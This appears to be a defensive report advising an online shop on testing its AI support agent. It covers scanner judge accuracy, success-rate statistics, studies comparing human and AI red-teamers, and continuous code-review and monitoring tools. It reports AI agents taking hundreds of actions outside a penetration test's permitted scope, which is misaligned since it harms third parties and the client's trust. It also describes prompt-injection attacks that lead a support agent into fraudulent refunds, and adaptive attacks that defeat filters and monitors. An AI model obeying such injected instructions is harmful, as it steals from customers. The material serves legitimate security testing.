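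Both garak and PyRIT now publish measurements of their judges, which makes it easier to choose a judge. The shop should check whether the figures cover the judge it plans to use. Not all of garak's detectors have scores, according to NVIDIA's *Detector Quality Metrics*. PyRIT treats any change to a judge's model, instructions or randomness setting as a new judge that needs its own measurements. The shop can also label a few hundred of its own agent's replies and test the judge on those.

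### How many of the flags are real?

Suppose a scanner makes 10,000 attempts and 1% of them succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 3% of the failures. Both rates are better than many of those above.

| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 297 | 387 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,603 | 9,613 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The report will list 387 successful attacks, of which only 90 are real, and give a success rate of 3.9% when the true rate is 1%. The judge rarely mistakes a failed attack for a successful one, but there are 99 times as many failures as successes, so these mistakes outnumber the real successes it finds.

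False alarms are less of a problem when the system is weak. If 30% of the attacks succeeded, the same judge would flag 2,910 attempts, and 2,700 of those flags (93%) would be correct. So precision measured on one set of replies can't be applied to another. In Gao's test set, about 45% of the replies were harmful, and 84% of the classifier's flags were correct. If 1% of the attacks had succeeded, only 6% of its flags would have been correct.

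If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (share of successes caught − false positive rate)

In the example, that gives (3.87 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or 1%. But a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the result a lot. If the judge actually flags 3.5% of failures and the shop believes it flags 3%, the formula will return 1% when the true answer is about 0.4%.

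Having someone read the flagged replies is safer. At two minutes each, 387 replies take about 13 hours. Model calls for the whole scan would cost around $270 at the prices above, while 13 hours of a specialist's time would cost almost $2,000 at Synack's lowest day rate. The shop's own staff could do most of the reading, since they know what a proper refund looks like.

They should also read some of the replies that the judge passed. In NVISO's scan of a demonstration chatbot, the judge passed 93% of the tests. A person then found one successful attack that the judge had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 87%. The percentages imply that there were only 15 tests, so a single verdict changed the result by almost seven points.

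### How likely is a rare attack to show up?

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, but a scanner may try the same email far fewer times. The chance is only about 5% with garak's default of five repeats, and just under 10% with the ten repeats in the shop's paper scan.

So it makes sense for the shop to repeat the refund attacks several hundred times and the attempts to learn the system prompt only a few times, because a rare successful refund attack does much more harm than a rare prompt leak.

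The reported attack success rate for a single system can vary widely depending on how a scanner counts. If an attack works 10% of the time, a scanner that counts each attempt will report 10%, while one that allows ten tries and records a success if any of them works will report about 65%. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* warns that different prompts and different definitions of an attempt and a success can together shift a reported rate by 50 percentage points or more. *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, a 2025 paper, argues that many claims that one system is safer than another rest on comparisons between rates measured in different ways.

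The shop can compare two models fairly if it uses the same attacks, number of tries, judge and settings for both.

### What does a result of zero mean?

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. Higher rates make such a run even less likely, so the upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is about 1%. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good estimate of this limit.

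By that rule, 1,200 clean attempts in the paper scan would put the limit at 0.25%. But the scanner sent only 120 different emails, and ten copies of the same email are not ten independent tests. If each email either always works or never does, the repeats add no information and the limit is 3 ÷ 120, or 2.5%. The right figure is probably between the two.

Successes that the judge misses also raise the limit. If a judge catches 76% of successes, as the one FAR.AI tested did, the true success rate could still be about 1.3% after 300 attempts with no detected success.

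garak reports a range of uncertainty with its results. NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* says that its default method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the scan's own results to see how much the rate varies. In its plain form this is no help with a clean scan, since every sample drawn from 300 failures will contain only failures. The shop should use the rule of three instead.

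The shop would need to run about 3,000 independent attacks to lower the limit to 0.1%, and that limit would still apply only to attacks similar to those in the scan.

### What a clean scan can miss

The *Red teaming* documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, tells users not to treat a scan that finds no problems as proof of safety. For the support agent, a clean scan is especially weak evidence of safety in five areas.

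The scan may never have reached some of the tools. If none of the 1,200 emails gets the agent to call the refund tool, the report will look the same as if the tool had rejected every fraudulent request. The shop can tell which happened by counting the calls in the tool's log. It should also be careful with tests in which the judge sees only the reply. NVISO's judge correctly failed the chatbot for returning a confidential file, but its stated reason was that the chatbot claimed to have shared real content. A judge that relies on such claims can't distinguish a real leak from an invented file.

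Scanners also don't test the shop's own rules unless somebody writes them down. A customer may get a £147 order refunded in three requests of £49, each below the £50 limit for human approval, without breaking any rule that a standard scan covers. Promptfoo can generate attacks on a custom policy, so the shop could test for this if somebody thought to write a rule against splitting refunds.

Scanners are also weak at testing long conversations. PyRIT and Promptfoo can send a series of messages, but a scan usually covers only a few short exchanges for each goal. A fraudster might write five polite emails over a week and then refer to a promise that the agent never made. Testing this properly requires many long conversations with different histories, and a wrong verdict at any point can end a conversation too early.

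A scanner may also find only one part of a serious flaw. It might report that the agent sometimes obeys a hidden instruction, but miss the broad order lookup and unchecked refund tool that let an attacker use this to steal. Most scanners judge each attack separately, so a person has to notice that the weaknesses can be combined.

Finally, no scanner's list of attacks is complete, so a system that blocks every prompt in an open-source scanner may still be vulnerable to others. Scanners that write new attacks are less predictable, but they are limited by the model that writes them and the number of tries it gets. Defences that passed fixed tests have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapted to them.

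## Do experts or machines find more?

The online shop could pay specialists about $20,000 to attack its support agent or run a scan for about $32. Three studies from 2025 compared people with machines, but none compared exactly these two options to see which would find more. They examined whether people who automate their attacks solve more puzzles, whether defences hold against attackers who adapt, and whether AI agents can match professionals on an ordinary computer network.

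### Puzzle-solvers who automate

Dreadnode, the testing company that CrowdStrike is buying, runs a free website called Crucible where people practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, a chatbot has a secret in its instructions, and the user tries to extract it by typing in a chat window or writing a program that sends the messages. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

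Only 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. They solved 69.5% when they automated at least part of the work and 47.6% when they did it all by hand.

Mulla and colleagues had to infer whether users worked manually or used automation, because nobody had asked them. They split each user's attempts at a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. Sessions with more than 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 in a minute, counted as automated, and those with ten or fewer attempts counted as manual. The researchers trained a classifier on these clear cases and a few they had labelled by hand, then used it to find other sessions that might be automated. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o reviewed those sessions, which counted as automated if either model classified them that way. In total, 868 of the 19,823 sessions were labelled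 automated. The researchers acknowledge that they probably mistook some people with regular habits for programs.

This way of sorting favours automation. A user who gives up after three messages goes into the manual group, while one who sends 1,500 goes into the automated group and has had 500 times as many chances to solve the challenge. Writing a program also takes some skill, even with Dreadnode's sample code, and a user who bothers to write one probably means to finish. The study can't show how much of the 22-point gap came from the programs and how much from the people who wrote them. Also, only 347 of roughly 6,600 user-challenge combinations involved automation, and some challenges had just one or two automated solutions.

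Users who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who mixed automated and manual sessions solved 63.1%. That doesn't mean human help makes automation worse. People who solve a challenge quickly by hand never need a program, so the mixed group probably includes many who had already got stuck. The same bias affects the times. Successful manual work took a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated work 11.6, but hardly anyone would write a program for a puzzle they could solve in 90 seconds. (The paper describes manual work as 5.2 times faster, although its own medians give nearly eight.)

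Dreadnode has a commercial interest in the result. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present the company's own attack agent and say it reduces weeks of work to hours. Pearce and Landers also worked on the Crucible study. Mulla and colleagues themselves discuss that study's selection bias and small samples, but a buyer who reads only its title will see just the conclusion that favors Dreadnode.

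### Defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used a fixed list of attacks or a general-purpose attack program that took no account of the defence.

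The team's own attacks used the results of earlier attempts to write new ones, as adaptive scanners do. One automated version used the target model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. Another trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success. A third, the search attack, had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 people and a first prize of $8,000.

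| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of the team's automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 tested) | Marks trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds protective instructions | Above 95% |
| Training (3 tested) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Filters (4 tested) | A separate model blocks suspicious text | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Hidden checks (2 tested) | Runs a secret test that an injection should disturb | 95% for one if the attacker knew its design, 76% if not; the other failed every time |

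These headline results vary with the model behind the defence. For example, the search attack succeeded only 47% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with one of the prompting defences. But adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. One trained model had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of fixed attacks, and the search attack raised it to 96%. If a supplier tells the shop that its filter blocks 99% of attacks, the shop should ask whether the attackers had a chance to adapt to the filter.

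The contest also allows a rough comparison between people and machines. Contestants and the search attack faced 29 of the same scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. The fixed attacks failed in all 29, the search attack succeeded in 69%, and each scenario had at least one contestant who succeeded. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

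Nasr and colleagues warn against reading much into those figures. Hundreds of people might attempt a scenario, but the search attack ran only once and would probably have done better over several independent runs. Contestants ranged from experts to beginners, so an average would understate what a good attacker can do. They also put more effort into some scenarios than others. Counting attempts doesn't resolve these problems, because a program can make hundreds of attempts in the time a person takes to think about one.

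The two sides also had different information. Contestants didn't know whether a defence was present, but the search attack had access to each attempt's suspicion score from some of the filters.

Even the contest's human success rate could be about 2% or 100%, depending on what a report counts. In the test of one hidden-check defence, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model. The 100% figure matters more for an attacker who needs to get in only once.

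### Professionals and agents on a university network

Neither of those studies tested a whole organisation. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals and several AI agents attacked a live university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices. They looked for default passwords, outdated software and exposed files, so the results concern conventional network security and are weak evidence of how well anyone would attack a chatbot.

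The researchers built an agent called ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others working on separate targets in parallel, and another component checks each finding before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the rest. Each participant's score combined how severe the valid findings were with how hard they were to find and exploit.

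| Rank | Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 (82%) | 95.2 |
| 3–6 | Four professionals | 35 of 35 | 65.0–90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 (55%) | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three professionals | 15 of 16 | 39.0–53.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two professionals | 6 of 7 | 25.4–26.4 |
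| 14–15 | CyAgent, two models | 8 of 12 | 19.4–23.6 |

Three other agents found nothing because two refused the task and the third stalled early. ARTEMIS placed second partly because of the scoring, since two professionals had 13 valid findings each and the better ARTEMIS version had nine.

The version that came second cost $59 an hour in model calls, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional on an average US salary. The $18 version came seventh. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the findings from the first ten counted. If the agents spent money at a steady rate, the cost of those ten hours works out as follows:

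| | ARTEMIS, several models | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | Average professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $59 | $18 | $60 |
| Cost of ten hours | $590 | $182 | $600 |
| Valid findings | 9 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Cost per valid finding | $66 | $30 | $87 |
| The same, with a $60-an-hour supervisor | $132 | $130 | – |

The last row matters because the agents did not work alone. A member of the research team watched them at all times, ready to stop them, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Paying one supervisor a professional's wage would double the cost of the better agent's findings and more than quadruple the cost of the cheaper agent's. The researchers used trained students, who presumably cost less.

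The comparison also omits the cost of building ARTEMIS and investigating its invalid submissions. The cheaper version made five, of which four were wrong and one was a duplicate. The human figure is too low for a client, who pays for more than a salary. Each professional in the study received a flat $2,000, or about $290 per valid finding. At Synack's day rates for senior testers, ten hours would cost $1,500 to $3,750, or roughly $220 to $540 per finding. So the agents were probably cheaper for a client, but the saving depends on who supervises them and how many false reports the client has to check.

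Four of the authors have ties to the testing company Gray Swan. One of them wrote on the company's website that purpose-built agents can outperform most professionals "at a fraction of the cost" (Jones, 2025, *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*). The results support a narrower claim, because the version of ARTEMIS that beat nine of the ten professionals had about the same hourly cost as they did, and the cheaper version beat only five.

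Participants had only about ten hours, while most penetration tests last a week or two. The IT staff also knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS after studying how one of the best professionals had worked, which may have helped that version. With so few participants, repeating the study could easily produce a different ranking.

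### Stronger machines in 2026

All three studies used models that are now well out of date. The biggest change since then has been in prompt injection. In December 2025 OpenAI described an automated attacker that could find new and realistic injections without human help. By July 2026 the company had a much stronger one. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training the newer attacker by having it attack other models while those models learned to resist. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of that kind. The researchers included Nasr, whose 2025 study had found people ahead of machines.

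The Decoder reported that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In one test it attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing the prices and cancelling other customers' orders, which is close to what the shop fears from its support agent.

OpenAI chose the scenarios and built the attacker, and the size of the gap must depend on how many people tried each scenario and for how long. In the 2025 contest, participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, but the best person who attempted them all did not. Still, a 71-point gap is too large to dismiss easily on these grounds.

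The shop can't use GPT-Red, though. According to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), OpenAI has released neither the model nor the details of its training, and earlier automated attackers found no successful injections against frontier models. A seller who offers "an AI attacker" may therefore be offering something far weaker. The shop still benefits indirectly if it rents a model trained against GPT-Red. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol fails six times less often on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, but about 3.8% of the stronger injections still get through.

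Some evidence suggests that people will fall further behind. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models. Jailbreaks succeeded much less often once the target scored higher than the attacker on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They predict that human attackers, whose ability stays fixed, will become less effective as models improve. But they tested no people and represented a human attacker by a single test score, and real attackers can use models to help them.

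Developers still seem to think it is worth paying people to find vulnerabilities. Gray Swan held its public prompt injection contest again in June, July and August 2026. Several frontier labs are now sponsoring a three-week bounty for injections that work on agents in real use, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Agents have improved at conventional hacking too. In September 2025, *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen et al., 2025) found that existing agents could hardly ever take control of realistic machines. Five months later, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis et al., 2026) tested agents alongside human teams in a university hacking contest with 17 new challenges. The best agent came second, and its model calls cost $96.32. Most of the human competitors were students, so the result doesn't show that the agent would have beaten professionals.

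The most informative comparison is *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers recruited 40 testers, paired them by experience and randomly chose one member of each pair who could use an AI agent. Each tester had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The agent also made one attempt on its own.

| | People alone | People with the agent | Agent alone |
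|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Best score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Found flaws in the internal network | 3 of 20 people | 13 of 20 people | No |
| Actions outside the permitted scope | 8 in total | 505 in total | 73 |

The agent was assigned at random, so the extra findings are much more likely to be an effect of the tool than the extra solutions in the Crucible study were. The agent alone also found more than the average person who used it. But it never got past the outer part of the network, and the highest scorer worked without it. The 505 actions outside the permitted scope would worry any client whose systems connect to other companies', although four people accounted for most of them.

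This result comes from a single network and one fairly inexpensive model, and few other studies can confirm it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a review of research on security agents, found that only about 12% of the papers it assessed compared agents with people. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue that current benchmarks are a poor guide to which testing agents do best on real targets. Most of them work for Ethiack, a testing company, but realistic comparisons are clearly scarce.

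### Which flaws each finds best

Machines have a clear advantage when an attack needs many variations. In one Crucible challenge, a chatbot had access to a database with a hidden table. A program failed 613 times to extract the table's contents and succeeded on the next attempt, long after most people would have given up.

Machines also do well at finding known weaknesses across many computers. ARTEMIS ran up to eight helpers at once, so it could follow up one lead while looking for others. One professional, by contrast, noticed an exposed staff directory and never went back to it. Persistence also helped both versions of ARTEMIS break into an old server whose web page modern browsers refused to load, while no professional got in.

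People used to be better than machines at inventing new kinds of prompt injection. For example, a Crucible user got a chatbot's secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a guessing game. GPT-Red suggests that the best machines are now better at this, but with the tools the shop can buy, it is probably still worth paying people to do it. The attacks people invent can also be reused. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes how organisers turned a public contest into a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, which software can now run against any new model.

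People are still better than machines at tests that involve pictures, screens or long conversations, though this may not last. GPT-Red is weak at attacks that use images or need several exchanges with the target, and OpenAI says its human testers still find attacks that it misses. In the university test, eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a remote-control page designed for a mouse. ARTEMIS struggled with the page and reported two minor faults in its settings instead. Lin and colleagues expected much of this gap to close as agents get better at using screens. For now, the shop should give these tests to a person.

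Serious flaws that combine several weaknesses are harder to assign to either experts or machines. The best professionals in the university test used one break-in to reach further, while ARTEMIS tended to report what it had found and move on. The agent in the 2026 trial also struggled to reach the internal network alone, but people who used it got there far more often than people who didn't. Agents seem to find it harder to notice an opening than to exploit it. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Someone who knows that the shop's refund tool accepts any card could direct an agent to it and might have a working way to steal money the same day.

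People and machines also miss different things. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the testers with the agent made 58 findings that the other group missed, and the testers without it made 16 that the first group missed, 11 of them rated high or critical. A second test by a different method is therefore likely to find something new even if the first was good.

None of the three 2025 studies tested for flaws in a company's own rules, such as one that lets a customer split a refund to avoid human approval. A specialist might find such a flaw by asking the finance team how approvals work, while a scanner needs someone to write the rule down first.

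## What can continuous tools catch between assessments?

The specialists and the scanner both tested the support agent on particular days, but the shop keeps changing it. Configuration drift is change to a deployed system's model, instructions, tools or filters that makes earlier test results outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

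### How last month's result goes out of date

Suppose the shop sent its agent 1,200 hostile emails last month and none of them produced a wrongful refund. A filter in front of the model blocked 900, and the model ignored the instructions in the other 300. Since then the supplier has updated the model, the shop has added a second refund tool that issues store credit, and staff have relaxed the filter because it was holding up genuine complaints. Taken one at a time, the changes have these effects:

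| Change | What the shop can no longer rely on | What it still can |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The 300 cases in which the model ignored the attack | The 900 blocked emails and the limits in the payment code |
| New store-credit tool | The conclusion that these emails cannot cost the shop money | Direct tests of the old refund tool |
| Relaxed filter | The 900 blocked emails | The 300 cases in which the model ignored the attack |

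Relaxing the filter does the most damage, because the 900 emails it blocked never reached the model and nobody knows how the model would have handled them. The shop can identify those emails only if its scan recorded which control stopped each one.

Some drift happens without any decision by the shop. If its software requests the "latest" version of a model, the supplier can replace the model overnight. Brundage and colleagues also count changes in how people use a system as drift. They want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of those conditions fails.

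The shop could do a simple version of this by storing the model version, tool permissions, filter settings and a fingerprint of the system prompt with each test report, and having a program compare them with the live system every night. The shop would then know which reports to stop trusting, although the program would not find any flaws.

### Four products called continuous

Sellers use the word "continuous" for four quite different things.

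| | Trigger | Input | Output | Typical failure | Current product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attack suite | A new release, or a schedule | Attacks sent to a test copy | Success rates to compare with the last run | Misses attacks unlike those in the suite | Promptfoo |
| Code-review agent | A code change, or a schedule | Source code and a threat model | Suspected flaws with evidence and a proposed fix | Flags safe code, and cannot see how the live system behaves | Codex Security; Claude Security, formerly Claude Code Security |
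| Autonomous penetration test | A request, or a new release | A running system and an agreed scope | Flaws, with the steps that exploit them | Runs out of time, or mistakes its own error for a break-in | AWS Continuum, XBOW |
| Monitoring of live use | Each real message or tool call | Emails, replies and logs | Alerts, or blocked messages | Sees an attack only once it has started | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails |

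A repeated attack suite is an ordinary scanner that runs automatically. When OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, it said the technology would help organisations monitor changes over time, according to TechInformed. Monitoring changes requires some attacks to stay the same from one run to the next. But fixed attacks become outdated, so the organisation also needs a second set that it keeps replacing.

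Small differences between runs mean little. If three of the shop's 1,200 emails succeed in May and six in June, the success rate has doubled, but nine successes would split at least that unevenly about half the time even if the agent hadn't changed.

### Agents that review source code

Codex Security and Claude Security both work with GitHub, where developers store code and propose changes. According to *Codex Security*, OpenAI's help page for the product, the agent first reads the code and writes a threat model, which the shop can correct. It next searches the project's history for existing flaws, then examines new changes as they arrive. When it suspects a flaw, it tries to reproduce it in an isolated environment, then proposes a fix for a person to accept or reject.

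Suppose a developer writes the store-credit tool and forgets to check that the order belongs to the person asking. Before the tool goes live, the review agent could trace the order number from the model's request to the payment code, find no check of who owns the order, and demonstrate the flaw with two test accounts.

Continuous tools have moved closer to the moment when code changes. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) announced scheduled scans in April, saying that customers wanted ongoing coverage instead of one-off audits. In September, OpenAI made the cloud version of Codex Security always-on, according to *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* (Daws, 2026). *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude Security started running inside GitHub's automated checks in December.

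Reviewing only the changed lines can miss new risks in unchanged code. The shop's order lookup may have been harmless when only staff could use it, but could become dangerous when a developer connects it to the support agent, even if the lookup's own code stays the same. According to *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026), GitHub now pairs its checks on proposed changes with scans of the whole project.

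Continuous tools have a few practical drawbacks. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* notes that findings posted on a proposed change are visible to anyone who can see that change, so a public project could reveal a flaw before anyone fixes it. Scans on a developer's own computer run with that person's permissions and don't pause for approval, so the computer should not hold passwords the scan doesn't need. OpenAI published the code of its command-line tool in July, but the scanner behind it was still open only to approved customers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*.

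### How accurate are they?

The developers have published large numbers, but these don't establish how much continuous tools can catch. When OpenAI launched Codex Security in March 2026, it said the product had scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved code changes) in 30 days and found 792 critical flaws and 10,561 high-severity ones. It presented the small share of commits with critical findings as a sign of low noise, but a tool that missed most critical flaws would also produce a small share. OpenAI also said that false positives had fallen by more than half during the trial, which could mean a drop from 80% to 39% or from 4% to 1.9%.

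By June the total had reached 30 million commits. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The findings marked by people are decent evidence that developers thought many of the reports were worth acting on. Neither figure measures how many reports were wrong or how many flaws the tool missed. Anthropic's two pages on Claude Security describe how the product re-examines each finding and rates its confidence, but they give no error rates. Anthropic's *Claude Security* says the research behind the product found over 500 unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software.

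Competitors have been more critical. Researchers at Checkmarx, which sells code scanners, ran an early version of Claude Code Security on one full codebase. According to VentureBeat, two of the eight vulnerabilities it reported were real. The researchers also found that developers could trick it into ignoring vulnerable code. One codebase is a tiny sample, and Anthropic has since changed the product.

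Comparisons by other sellers contradict one another. DeepSource scored tools on 165 real vulnerabilities using F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, and OpenAI's Codex got 77.7% to Claude Code's 62.4%. But Endor Labs reported finding 2.6 times as many real vulnerabilities as Claude and 3.5 times as many as Codex, which puts Claude ahead of Codex. Each company's product came first in its own test. The tests used different code, and Endor Labs points out that AI tools give different results from one run to the next. A buyer would learn more by running two products several times on one of its own projects.

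The most detailed measurements come from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, which sells a rival service. AWS's *The state of AI for security* presents a benchmark of code samples, about half vulnerable and half safe, in which the safe ones are designed to look dangerous. AWS tested 12 models in a single pass, with and without an instruction to prove that an attack would work. These are four of them:

| Model | Plain instructions: safe code flagged | Plain instructions: flaws missed | Asked for proof: safe code flagged | Asked for proof: flaws missed |
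|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |

No model kept both its false-alarm rate and its missed-flaw rate below 10%. Asking the models for proof reduced false alarms, but they then missed more real flaws. AWS explains that a working exploit proves that a flaw exists, while nothing comparable proves that code is safe. When a model fails to write an exploit, the code may be safe or the model may have missed a flaw. Some samples were harder still because the safe and vulnerable versions had identical code, and the models tended to ignore the network rule elsewhere that made one of them safe.

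AWS did not test Codex Security or Claude Security, which use tools and check their findings in several stages, so these figures shouldn't be read as error rates for either product. Ordinary safe code also looks less suspicious than AWS's samples, and the newest models in the test already have successors.

With enough money, a strong model can find many real flaws. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 distinct flaws in one scan of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model built a working exploit for each, so false positives were hardly an issue. The scan cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. The shop can't buy that model, but the result makes it hard to argue that well-reviewed code has few flaws left.

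Even a perfect code reviewer would cover only part of security assessment. VentureBeat lists areas that neither company's product covered at launch, including outside components, server settings and attacks on the running system.

### Autonomous tests of the running system

In an autonomous penetration test, an AI agent attacks the running system. It explores the shop's website and staff dashboard, tries attacks, and follows up on those that seem to work. AWS made such a service generally available in March 2026 and has since renamed it Continuum for penetration testing.

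AWS charges $50 per task-hour and bills for each task running in parallel. If ten tasks run at once for two hours each, the shop waits two hours and pays $1,000. One such test a month would cost $12,000 a year, less than the $18,300 that Synack cites as the average cost of a single penetration test, though the two may not cover the same things.

In August, AWS (2026) began letting customers cap a test's task-hours, for example at 20 or 30, and the test stops when it reaches the cap. A report with no findings might therefore mean that the dashboard is secure or that the agent never reached it, so the shop should check what the test covered. Codex Security also pauses scanning if the customer's funds run out, so the shop should set an alarm for scans that fail to run.

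Sellers make impressive claims for these agents. In *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, Ziegler (2026) of XBOW says the company's agents submitted over 1,060 vulnerabilities to a bug bounty platform in two years and once matched a senior tester's 40-hour assessment in 28 minutes. Strobes' *Autonomous Pentesting Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) reports 45 validated findings, of which only 37 were exploitable, and no false positives from a run on one public application that cost about $1,100. Strobes ran and scored this test itself, and took its competitors' figures from someone else's test.

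An agent can report a false positive even when it runs real commands. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes an agent that seemed to have stolen a server's password file but, because of a quoting mistake in its command, had read the file on its own machine. Testers can guard against this by putting a random code on the test server and accepting a claimed break-in only if the agent returns the code. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), XBOW gives customers a record of every action its agent takes so they can replay an attack themselves.

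### Monitoring live use

Monitoring is the only one of the four that covers activity by real attackers and customers. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, for example, can detect suspected prompt attacks, and Microsoft tells companies to verify that runtime protection is on before they roll out an agent widely. A monitor that blocks suspicious messages can stop an attack, but if it only raises alerts, someone has to limit the damage. Attackers can learn to get past either kind, as adaptive attacks got past the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested.

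Monitors also generate false alarms. If the shop gets 1,000 emails a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, staff must check ten harmless emails a day to catch perhaps one real attack a month.

To catch the worst harms, the shop would do better to monitor the agent's actions. A few lines of code can raise an alarm whenever a refund goes to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order. Another rule can add up the refunds on each order, which would catch a customer who splits a large refund to avoid human approval. These rules don't depend on how anyone words an email, and they keep working when the model changes.

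### How long does a flaw wait?

The usual argument for continuous testing is that it finds flaws sooner after they appear. If flaws appear at an even rate and each assessment finds every flaw present, a flaw goes undetected for half the time between assessments on average. With annual assessments, that average is six months, but a flaw that appears the day after an assessment goes undetected for almost a year.

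| Schedule | Calculation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Annual assessment | 12 ÷ 2 | 6 months |
| Quarterly assessments | 3 ÷ 2 | 1.5 months, or about six weeks |
| Annual assessment, plus a scan at each release that catches 60% | (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 6) | 2.4 months |
| Quarterly assessments, plus the same scan | (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 1.5) | 0.6 months, or about 18 days |

The scan finds six in ten flaws immediately, but the other four still go undetected for six months. Averaging these two very different groups gives 2.4 months, which makes the scan appear to provide most of the benefit of quarterly assessments for far less money.

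Those four may well be the most serious, since scanners tend to miss combined weaknesses and holes in the shop's own rules. Suppose ten flaws appear in a year. Each of the six the scan catches would cost the shop £100 for every month it stayed open, and each of the other four would cost £1,000 a month. With only an annual assessment, the expected loss is £27,600. Adding the scan cuts the average wait by 60% but reduces the expected loss by only 13%, to £24,000.

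The calculation also makes generous assumptions. It treats an assessment as instantaneous and counts time only until someone finds a flaw, not until someone fixes it. It assumes that every flaw arrives with a release, when the scan runs. But a new attack technique can make unchanged code vulnerable at any time, which is a good reason to scan on a schedule as well as at each release.

On the most generous assumption, that assessments find every flaw, a flaw goes undetected for half the interval between assessments on average. If each assessment instead has an independent 70% chance of finding a given flaw, the possibility of missing it adds an average of 0.3 ÷ 0.7 of an interval. The total is about 11 months with annual assessments and 2.8 months with quarterly ones. If the assessors use the same methods every time, their chances aren't independent, and some flaws may never be found.

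### Turning an expert's finding into a regression test

A regression test checks that an old fault has not come back. The specialists' most serious finding was the email that, about once in 50 attempts, got another customer's order refunded to a stranger's card. The shop can turn it into a permanent test in four steps:

1. Call the refund tool directly, without the model, and request a refund to a card that didn't pay for the order. The payment code must refuse.
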